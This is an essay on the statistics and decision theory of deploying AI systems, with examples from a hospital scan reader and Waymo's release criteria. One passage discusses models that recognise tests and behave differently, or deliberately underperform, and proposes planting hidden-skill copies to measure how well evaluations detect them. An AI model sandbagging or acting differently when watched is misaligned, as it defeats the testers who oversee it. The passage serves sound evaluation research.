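The formulas treat the trials as a random sample of real use, which test sets rarely are. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of ordinary medical questions and to 5% of unusual ones, such as those from a confused patient writing in a second language. If 1% of the test questions are unusual, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.15%. If 10% of real questions are unusual, users will experience a rate of 0.59%, about four times as high. Adding more test questions in the same proportions would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but would not move it toward 0.59%.

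A better approach is to measure the failure rate separately for each kind of question and weight the results by how often each kind comes up in real use. Waymo similarly gives more weight in its comparison figures to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

This requires knowing what real use looks like. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that AI benchmarks are designed to leave out the variety in how people phrase requests, adapt tools and act on answers, even though that variety affects whether a deployment goes well. They compare benchmarks to clinical trials and want an AI equivalent of the monitoring that drugs receive after approval. They point out that a score such as "11% hallucination rate" is of little use to someone who doesn't know 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions. They plan to observe large panels of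 people using commercial systems on realistic tasks. The argument is sound, but they do not measure how much benchmark results differ from results in real use.

A system's error rate can differ greatly between settings. The Danish hospital's scan reader raised false alarms at more than four times the rate reported in its regulatory clearance. Waymo's cars have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, where human drivers also crash more often. Scaling the Phoenix figure by the difference in human crash rates would have predicted 0.72 for Los Angeles, which is still too low.

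Moving to freeways is a bigger change than moving to a new city, and Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from their comparisons. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. More than 200 million miles on surface streets had not shown whether the cars could handle freeway construction sites.

### After an update

A retrained model is, strictly speaking, a new system with no test record. The old model's record is still useful evidence, but relying on it unchanged assumes that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to retrained models by having the assessor state how sure they are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

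Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, all without a death. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

One per cent of doubt has such a large effect because the claim allows only 5% in total, and doubt about the old version already accounts for all of it.

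The same proportions apply to software. A developer who is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in a million uses would need about 7,500 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. After an update, the developer would need about 2,100 more if they were 99% sure the update did no harm, and about 18,500 more if they were 80% sure.

Strangely, under this method, extending the old version's clean record beyond a certain point increases the number of miles the new version needs. A very long clean record suggests that the old version is nearly perfect, and the assessor's 20% doubt covers the case where the old version is excellent and the new one is not. This result comes from always assuming the worst prior, but it is also a fair warning against assuming that an update is safe because its predecessor was.

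Zhao and colleagues (2019) note that a redesign after an accident can make the earlier test data obsolete. A developer may therefore have to start testing again after repairing a fault, but can keep the existing data by blaming the accident on bad luck. Regulators should make sure that developers don't benefit from leaving faults unrepaired.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. The 95% and 82% reductions therefore describe an average of past versions, weighted towards recent ones because mileage has grown. The company whose interviewing agent Zhang and Esposito studied had the same problem on a shorter timescale, because its evaluations went out of date after about five weeks.

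### Trials that repeat each other

Testers of language models often run the same task several times. Suppose the 30,000 clean trials were really 300 questions asked 100 times each. If the model gives the same result every time it is asked a given question, the repeats add no information. The testers then have, in effect, 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

In practice, repeats of a question are similar without being identical. Statisticians measure the similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when repeats are independent and 1 when they always agree. With *m* repeats of each question,

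effective trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Even if the correlation is only 0.1, the 30,000 trials give as much information as about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 900. Asking 30,000 different questions would avoid this loss of information, provided they are not all small variations on a few templates.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, normally runs each task ten times per model, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Repeated runs show how reliably a model can do that task, but they show little about how it would do on other tasks. The tests on the simulated company network from the previous section have the same limitation, since every run was against that one network and a real attacker would face a different one.

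Failures in use are also correlated, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. An average of 100 failures a day could mean 100 every day, or none for 364 days and then 36,500 on the next, after someone publishes a trick that works on every copy. A company that can handle 100 failures a day would not cope with 36,500 at once.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

When testers look for a dangerous ability, a success proves that the model has it, but a failure may only mean that the model lacked the right tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave it a better **scaffold**, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The same model exploited 71% of the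 flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

AISI found that scaffolds had a smaller but more general effect. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the success rate on a standard set of programming tasks by almost 40% over the strongest model with a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or scores are close to the benchmark's maximum. In the past, a new model with a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. A developer who tests a new model with a basic scaffold could therefore rate it as less capable than a system people already have.

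Too small a computing budget can also make a model look weaker than it is, as on the simulated network.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart set out what must be true for a model's failure on a test task to count as evidence of safety. The testers must have thought of every route to harm. A model that fails the test task must also be unable to do the real one, which may not be so if there is another way to reach the same end. And the testers must have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as anyone else could. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, have outside experts check them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

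They also admit that the last assumption is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. Testers only need to do better than the attackers, and a developer can give its testers advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. An amateur with ordinary access would find it hard to get more out of the model than the testers did. The argument fails if someone steals the model or if the attacker is a government with more expertise than the testers. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot place an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right if the limit has to be certain, but a developer deciding on a release only needs a test that catches dangerous models often enough to improve the decision.

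A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models released up to October 2025. It found that some could deliberately underperform when instructed to, but it had no evidence of any model doing so unprompted. That lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the testers would have noticed deliberate underperformance.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 3 million trials without a failure put a bound only on its failure rate in tests. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training may force a model to reveal an ability it is hiding, but only if people have examples of that ability to train it on. Testers can also make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or examine samples of real use after release.

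### What a weaker test is worth

Each of these problems can lower the detection rate, and the hospital can calculate what that costs. With a 10% chance that the scan reader does not work, a loss of 100 if it is bad and a gain of 20 if it is good, the value of the test is

EVSI = 10 × detection rate − 18 × false-alarm rate

as long as the result can change the decision. The false-alarm rate is still 0.1, so the second term is 1.8. Taking the cost of delay as a fixed 3 units gives the last column:

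| Detection rate | Chance that the tool is bad after a pass | EVSI | After the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 6.2 | +3.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.48 | 6.0% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.18 or lower | 9.2% or higher | 0 | −3.0 |

The detection rate could plausibly fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose the silent run happens in a quiet month, when an experienced radiographer positions every patient and the scans are unusually clear. If those conditions have a five in eight chance of making a bad tool look like a good one, the detection rate is 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3. The test still has some value, but not enough to justify the delay, so the hospital should either deploy at once or find a better test.

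Overestimating a test's detection rate does more harm to a hospital with more doubts about the tool. Suppose the hospital that put the chance of a bad tool at 22% believes the detection rate is 0.8 when it is really 0.3. It will deploy after a pass and lose 1.4 units a year on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by skipping the test. If it had known the real rate, it would not have deployed even after a pass. For this hospital, any test with a detection rate below about 0.36 is worthless.

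The developer of a general-purpose model has even less room for error. In the earlier example, the developer thought there was a 5% chance that its model was dangerous, and would drop its safeguards only if a pass reduced that chance below 1%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the test needs a detection rate of at least 0.83, so a detection rate of 0.9 is good enough. But if there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability from the testers completely, the detection rate falls to 0.81. The test is then worth nothing for that decision, because the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result.

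### Testing the test

The hospital can't learn the detection rate from the silent run, because it has only one tool and doesn't know whether that tool works. It needs tools that it knows to be bad. The vendor could make some, for example by retraining the scan reader without scans from elderly patients, or the hospital could use old versions with known faults. Staff would then put each one through the whole test without knowing which were faulty, and count how many they flagged.

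The statistical limits apply here too. If staff flag eight of ten bad tools, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. That range includes rates below 48%, at which the test isn't worth the delay.

For a single decision, the hospital can use the average detection rate, because the value of the test rises linearly with that rate. The width of the range therefore matters less than it seems. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. At the average of 0.55, the test is worth 3.7. Subtracting the loss from delay leaves a gain of 0.7, so the hospital should run the test.

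The hospital would do better still to find out which rate is right. If the rate is 0.8, it runs the test and gains 3.2. If the rate is 0.3, it skips the test and gains nothing. The average is 1.6, which is 0.9 more than running the test without knowing the rate. Trying the test on known-bad tools is therefore worth up to 0.9 units. That is a modest sum, but a vendor selling to many hospitals could recover it many times over.

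Uncertainty about the test's detection rate matters more when the hospital repeats the test. If the rate were known to be 0.55, a bad tool would pass two independent runs 20% of the time. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3, a bad tool passes both runs 26.5% of the time, because a test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. A second test of a different kind is usually worth more than a repeat.

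Software engineers use a related method to estimate how many errors remain in a program. Suppose someone plants 20 errors, and testers find 15 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found three-quarters of each kind, so the program had 16 real errors and four are left.

A developer could test its dangerous-capability evaluations in the same way. It could train copies of a model to have some forbidden skill, instruct some of those copies to hide it, mix them all with harmless copies, and give the whole set to testers. AISI found that some models can underperform on request, which suggests that such copies are feasible to make. The share of dangerous copies that the testers identify would be an estimate of the detection rate.

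The estimate will tend to be too high, because people plant the faults they can think of, and a model told to hide a skill may hide it less well than one that learned to do so in training. Developers should therefore lower the figure before using it. If the hospital's test catches 80% of planted faults, but staff think there is a one in four chance that a real fault would be of a kind the test never catches, the rate to use is 60%. The test is then worth 4.2 units, still more than the 3 it costs.

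## When should one wait, deploy in stages, or not rely on expected value?

So far the hospital has tested its scan reader before relying on it, but it could also learn by using it. Suppose it puts the tool into full use and finds out for certain, within the first tenth of the year, whether the tool works there. If it does, the hospital keeps it and gains the full 20 units. If it doesn't, the hospital withdraws it after about five weeks, when it has done a tenth of its damage. The expected value is

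0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17

Committing to the tool for the whole year is worth 8, and deciding after a perfect, instant test is worth 18. A short period of real use gives most of the 10 that perfect information could add.

This works only if harm shows early and the hospital can withdraw the tool. If staff take half the year to notice that the tool is bad, the value drops to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. If they notice at once but there is a 50% chance that the hospital can't withdraw it, perhaps because its night radiologist has left, the value is 12.5.

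Five weeks is also too short to be certain whether the tool is good, because the hospital would see only about 25 bleeds. A test of that size caught 58% of bad tools and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. With those rates, five weeks of real use is worth 11.6, compared with 10.8 for a silent run of the same length. The gain is small, and patients bear the risk. Real use may also produce worse evidence, because radiologists who trust the tool may overlook the same bleeds it does, and nobody counts those until a patient comes back. A silent run avoids this because radiologists read every scan without the tool's help.

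Using the tool on only a tenth of the scans would be safer but slower. The hospital would need a year to see as many bleeds as it would in five weeks of full use, and that year would be worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Small stages make more sense when the hospital can't undo the harm, or when a small group would reveal the problem as quickly as a large one.

### Commitments that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to build on wild land now or wait. Building destroys the land for good, while waiting keeps both choices open in case new information changes the answer. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open **option value**.

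Suppose the scan reader's vendor offers a two-year contract that the hospital can't break. Signing has an expected value of 8 a year, or 16 in total. Other hospitals already use the tool, and their results will show within a year whether it would work here. If the hospital waits for those results, it gains nothing in the first year and 18 on average in the second. It should wait, even though signing has a positive expected value, because signing would gain it 8 in the first year but give up information worth 10 in the second. If the contract let the hospital leave after a year, it should sign at once, because the two years would then be worth 8 + 18 = 26.

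*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that adopt AI while the models keep improving. A company that deploys now builds its systems around today's model and may benefit from only part of later improvements. If it waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own use of AI. A pilot costs a little and lets the company learn without committing. But a pilot creates an option only if the possible loss is limited and the results could change whether managers extend it.

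Competition also reduces the value of waiting. If there is more than an 11% chance that the vendor's offer will disappear within the year, the hospital should sign, because waiting would then be worth less than 0.89 × 18, or about 16, which is the value of signing now. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each developer weighs the chance of being first against the risk of causing a catastrophe by deploying too early. A rival can remove a developer's reason to wait without making early release any safer for the public.

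### Does learning require release?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch to a faster-growing technology that might cause a disaster. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would cause damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors could not switch back.

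Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By the model's formula, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology very slowly at first, with no more than about 5% of sectors using it after 20 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

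In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities and discount the future at 4% a year. When output grows at 3.8%, output 20 years from now counts for about 96% as much as output today, so the planner loses very little from a long delay. That is reasonable for a planner with an endless horizon, but a long delay matters much more to a 60-year-old patient waiting for a cure. When damages are small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

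Their model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy using AI. If adopters can later stop using AI, the best choice is then to adopt fully or not at all, because society learns less and gains less from a partial release.

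With the hospital's numbers and two equal years, Gans's model raises the threshold for adopting from a 17% chance that the tool is bad to about 29%. A hospital that puts the chance at 22% expects to lose 6.4 units in the first year. It expects to gain 15.6 in the second, because it will keep the tool only if it works. If nobody can reverse the adoption, the best share to adopt in the first year is everything when the chance is below 9%, half when it is 17%, and nothing when it is above about 19%. (Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come from reworking the model.)

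The two models reach different conclusions about waiting because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that a pause is justified by what people learn during it. Gans notes that laboratory learning suits products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, and is harder when people change their behaviour in response to the product. The same AI system can require both laboratory learning and learning from use. Testers can find out before release whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how much less carefully radiologists will read scans after a year of using an AI tool.

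Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a trial on a limited group of users. In their model, the chance that the trial reveals anything is

(number of users in the trial / number needed to be certain)^α

where α is below 1. If α is 0.5 and certainty would take the whole population, a trial on 1% of people has a 10% chance of revealing something, and a trial on 25% has a 50% chance. A small trial is therefore better than its size suggests, though nobody has measured α for an AI system. The model also allows short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, which is realistic, since staff may check a new tool closely for a month and then stop.

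Guerreiro and colleagues argue that a tax on harm would not make developers cautious enough if they are more optimistic than everyone else. If a developer would have to pay 100 for a disaster and thinks the chance of one is 1%, it expects to pay 1, while a regulator who thinks the chance is 10% expects a loss of 10. They propose that the regulator instead decide whether to allow release or require a trial, then use the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. In the model, this gives the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, provided the regulator's own beliefs are sound.

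Acemoglu and Lensman suggest staging deployment by sector. They show that a regulator who keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can do better than one who lets firms choose freely.

A developer cannot release a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for public download on a trial basis, because the release cannot be reversed. It can still give selected defenders, such as companies that protect hospital networks, access first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes such a head start in a mathematical model of open release. The chance that defenders finish their work within the head start is 1 − e^(−μτ), where τ is the length of the head start and μ is how fast they work. If μ is 2 per year, six months gives a 63% chance and a year gives 86%. The second six months adds only 23 percentage points, but users wait just as long for it as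 for the first.

### The case against waiting

People choosing a policy often can't agree on how likely different futures are. Researchers at RAND developed **robust decision making** for this situation. Analysts list the possible policies and a large number of plausible futures, without assigning probabilities to the futures. They calculate how each policy does in each future, look for the conditions in which the policy does badly, and use these to improve the policies. They often measure a policy's **regret**, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

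Suppose the hospital can't agree on whether the chance of a bad tool is 5%, 20% or 40%. The table gives the regret for each of the hospital's three options. As before, restricted use gains 8 units if the tool works and loses 20 if it does not.

| Option | Chance is 5% | Chance is 20% | Chance is 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0 | 6.4 | 28 | 28 |
| Restricted use | 7.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
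| No use | 14 | 2.4 | 0 | 14 |

Restricted use is never far from the best option, so the hospital can choose it without settling the argument. But without the 40% column, full use has the smallest maximum regret, 6.4. The method doesn't need probabilities, but its result can depend on which futures the table includes.

The best-known study of this kind for AI concerns driverless cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths with and without such cars. Users supply their own guesses about how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, and how much driving increases as a result.

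Kalra and Groves used it to compare, across 500 futures, policies that allow autonomous cars once they are 10%, 75%, or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term, when the difference was often more than half a million lives.

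RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early deployment saves more lives because it starts 20 years sooner, and the cars drive few miles while they are only slightly safer than people, so their remaining faults do little harm.

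The result depends on the cars improving mainly by driving a lot. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well as deploying early if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's record now makes it look quite plausible. With about 4,000 cars, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is past the 75% mark. All its driverless miles come to less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. The comparison is imperfect because RAND's study was about deaths, not injuries. Waymo's limited service was also a form of early release. Its record is therefore evidence against waiting for perfection before any public use, but also against the idea that millions of people must buy the cars before they can get much better.

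Early release also risks a public backlash. Nidhi Kalra warned that anger over one crash could bring the industry to a halt, and thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. If early release saves 1.1 million lives unless a backlash ends the technology for good, and waiting saves 580,000 for certain, early release still saves more lives in expectation unless the chance of such a backlash is above about 47%. In 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the service the following year. The backlash ended Cruise's service but not the industry. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was serving ten American cities by early 2026.

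Others object to the comparison itself. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that claims about lives saved draw attention away from other ways to make roads safer. The RAND model compares futures with and without driverless cars, so it can't show whether the same money would save more lives if cities spent it on safer junctions. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats a lower total of harm as only the starting point. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

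### When the loss is very large

Suppose the loss is 10,000 instead of the 100 used in all the hospital's calculations, perhaps because the system is a general-purpose model that could help someone start an epidemic. With a benefit of 20, the decision threshold falls from 17% to about 0.2%.

Tests can hardly establish a probability that low. If the developer starts with a 10% probability that the system is dangerous and its test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a pass brings the probability below 0.2% only if the detection rate is above 98.4%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the test on about 185 systems with planted faults and catch every one. Even then, a 2% chance that a dangerous model could hide its ability would push the detection rate below 98.4%.

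The decision then depends on judgements that the developer can't check. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 1%, release has an expected value of about +10 by the first estimate and −80 by the second, and no practical amount of testing will show which is right.

People have therefore proposed other rules. The table applies three of them to three imaginary systems that could each cause a loss of 10,000. **Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

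| System | Benefit if all goes well | Chance of the loss | Expected value | Cap of 1% on the chance | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0.1% | +10 | Allow | Reject |
| Q | 2,000 | 5% | +1,400 | Reject | Reject |
| R | 5 | 0.5% | −45 | Allow | Reject |

Expected value counts every outcome, including the benefits people lose when a developer holds a system back. Its defenders can also cite theorems by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising some expected value. Someone who especially dreads large losses can assign them larger negative values.

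The best-known objection to relying on expected value is that a tiny chance of a large enough prize or disaster outweighs everything else, which can support recklessness as easily as caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He considers only people alive now. In his simplest model, going ahead raises their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is 97%, provided success would make their remaining lives more than about 33 times as long. Bostrom doesn't present 97% as acceptable, and his later models include more considerations. For many settings of those models, the best strategy is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract,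 reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics point out that, under the simplest model, it would also be acceptable to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for a very long time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a milder version of the same conclusion, that risks of a few percent can easily look like a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish decision makers should accept even higher risks.

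**A cap on the probability of catastrophe** protects people who never agreed to the gamble. No promised benefit can loosen it, so it rejects system Q. The main objection is that it ignores benefits, so it allows system R, which is a bad bargain. It can also forbid the safer choice. If a rival is about to release a system with a 2% chance of catastrophe, a 1% cap would stop a developer from releasing a 1.5% system that would replace it. Applying the cap first and then choosing by expected value among the remaining options easily fixes the first problem and leaves only P. Fixing the second requires an agreement that also covers the rival.

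A cap on the risk of catastrophe also needs to specify the period it covers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests a limit of 1% per company per month as an example. A company that stayed at that limit for 30 months would have about a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe over that time.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise such a monthly cap and also limit how long it delays development. The scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. A company using all its computing power for safety would need about 17 months to do this, which fits within the 30 months available (18 of development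 plus a permitted delay of 12). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could keep both promises.

Keeping them in practice takes somewhat higher productivity, because the company also needs computing power for development. One schedule starts with safety research alone and then repeats the original development path. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts development a year late can follow the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity that makes this work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

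Gan also distinguishes the danger of running a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause without safety research therefore only adds months of exposure to the current model. The same point about learning follows from Gans's model.

**Maximin** needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them and the worst outcome would be intolerable. But it considers only the worst outcome, however unlikely. It would forbid the hospital from ever using a scan reader, since any tool could turn out to be bad. The economist John Harsanyi objected in the 1970s that people who followed maximin would never cross a road. It is more useful for choosing how to regulate than for choosing whether to release. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning about the dangers of its own product.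 The policy with the best worst case is a firm limit on the quantity of development, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. A simple tax does badly if the company becomes slightly too optimistic.

**Precaution** has a moderate form and a strong one. The moderate form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. This is hard to disagree with, but it gives no guidance on how much protection is enough. The strong form puts the burden of proof on the developer. Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* (2018) describes it as requiring innovators to prove that a new technology will not harm society, and objects that people die on the roads while regulators wait for proof. The objection is sound for driverless cars, because human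 drivers already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. It is weaker when the harm from a bad release is irreversible and much larger than the harm from waiting.

Precaution can be consistent with expected value. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner who considers only averages still adopts the technology slowly, because some of the damage is permanent and more information becomes available over time. A hospital or regulator should therefore calculate the option value before abandoning expected value, since it often explains most of the wish to be careful. For a loss as large as 10,000, it makes sense to add a cap, mainly because the probability in the calculation is too uncertain to be the sole basis for the decision.

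### Handing over one kind of decision

A developer or user can also limit a release to certain tasks. Herrmann and colleagues proved that near-perfect agreement of aims is necessary only for someone willing to hand over every decision, since two parties whose aims differ at all will usually disagree on some choice. Handing over every decision also requires complete trust in the AI's estimates, even when the aims are identical. If the person learns that the AI expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, they must expect at least that much too.

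For a single kind of decision, the person can compare what they gain from the AI's knowledge with what they lose from its different aims. In one of the paper's examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob, who stands for the AI, can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth 2.33. But Bob values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. Letting him decide is therefore worth only 1.92, so she should decide herself.

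In another example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut because the average is negative. Bob can again rule out one value, but he gives large sums less weight than she does, so the possible $400 loss worries him less. If he rules out the $25, for example, he opens the box even though the remaining values average −$25. Letting him decide is still worth about $23 to Alice on average, because the benefit of his information outweighs the harm from his attitude to large sums. If he shared her attitude, it would be worth about $29. The paper has Alice pay him $50 and still recommends that she delegate, but judged by the plain average, she should pay at most $23.

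An AI may also have options that the person doesn't. Suppose Alice can choose only among three boxes, which give her 0.67 on average, and Bob can also choose two better ones, which raises the average to 1.9. She gains by delegating even though he knows no more than she does. Having more options can also be dangerous, since an AI that handles automated negotiations may enter high-stakes situations that its user would never have faced.

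Herrmann and colleagues suggest that someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision could try delegating, track the results and switch to whichever option works better. In their simulations, this method settles on the better choice. They add that learning by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The hospital can let its tool reorder the queue for a few weeks and stop if patients wait longer, but a system that could lose 10,000 units at its first mistake might leave no chance to try again.

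## How do developers and regulators decide now?

Companies that release driverless cars and general-purpose models already use parts of the formal methods. They set targets in advance, judge several qualities together, expand releases in stages and write arguments about the remaining risk. Their published accounts rarely include the numbers the hospital needed, such as the size of the loss or the value of another test.

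### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo reviews every major change, such as new software, a new city or a new type of vehicle, before it goes into service. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, no driverless-car company had previously published this much about its safety process. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper, lists the twelve criteria for these reviews.

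| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the equipment, the driving and the operation of the service |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what the attack could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that another road user starts, compared with a reference driver |
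| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could badly injure someone, including how often new kinds turn up |
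| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff deal with known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending it |

Safety criteria for self-driving cars cover both the car itself and whether staff have done the safety work properly. One benchmark for collision avoidance is an imaginary driver who is never impaired and is always watching the potential collision. The car gets a score for each group of scenarios, and each group has its own passing mark.

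Waymo sets its targets before each review, so a team can't change a target to fit a disappointing result. Favarò and colleagues leave the numerical targets out of their paper, although Waymo has published some elsewhere. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

According to the paper, nobody can yet add risks as different as those covered by Waymo's twelve criteria into one figure. Waymo's senior staff instead read the twelve results together and judge the overall residual risk. No criterion formally outranks another. A single event can block a release, and this has happened, but one missed target seldom does. New criteria usually start as background information and count fully only later, so the twelve don't carry equal weight, though the paper gives no weights.

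This avoids the false precision of a weighted sum, and judging each release against fixed targets rules out rank reversal. But it leaves board members to judge how far a good result on one measure makes up for a bad result on another. Suppose a release easily beats its collision target but misses its target for stranded cars. Two boards with the same reports could decide differently and be unable to show where they disagreed. Waymo could ask its board members for swing weights, compare the weighted result with their overall judgement, and discuss any difference, without having to let the weighted result decide.

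Three levels of Waymo staff take part. The person responsible for each method proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the review and approves the release after it. A separate Waymo team writes the safety case so that people don't have to defend their own methods.

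The board's approval also sets the conditions in which the cars may drive (denser fog, for example), how fast the release spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how the company divides that mileage among cities. If there is a 5% chance that a release causes an average of one extra serious injury per million miles, the expected number of extra injuries is 1 over 20 million miles and 0.05 over 1 million. The lower limit is safer but provides less information, because even a bad release would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without causing an extra serious injury. Waymo therefore needs to watch for warning signs that occur more often than serious injuries, and it checks during each rollout whether the cars perform as it predicted.

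### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May because of construction sites, then resumed it. After the ban, it paused freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

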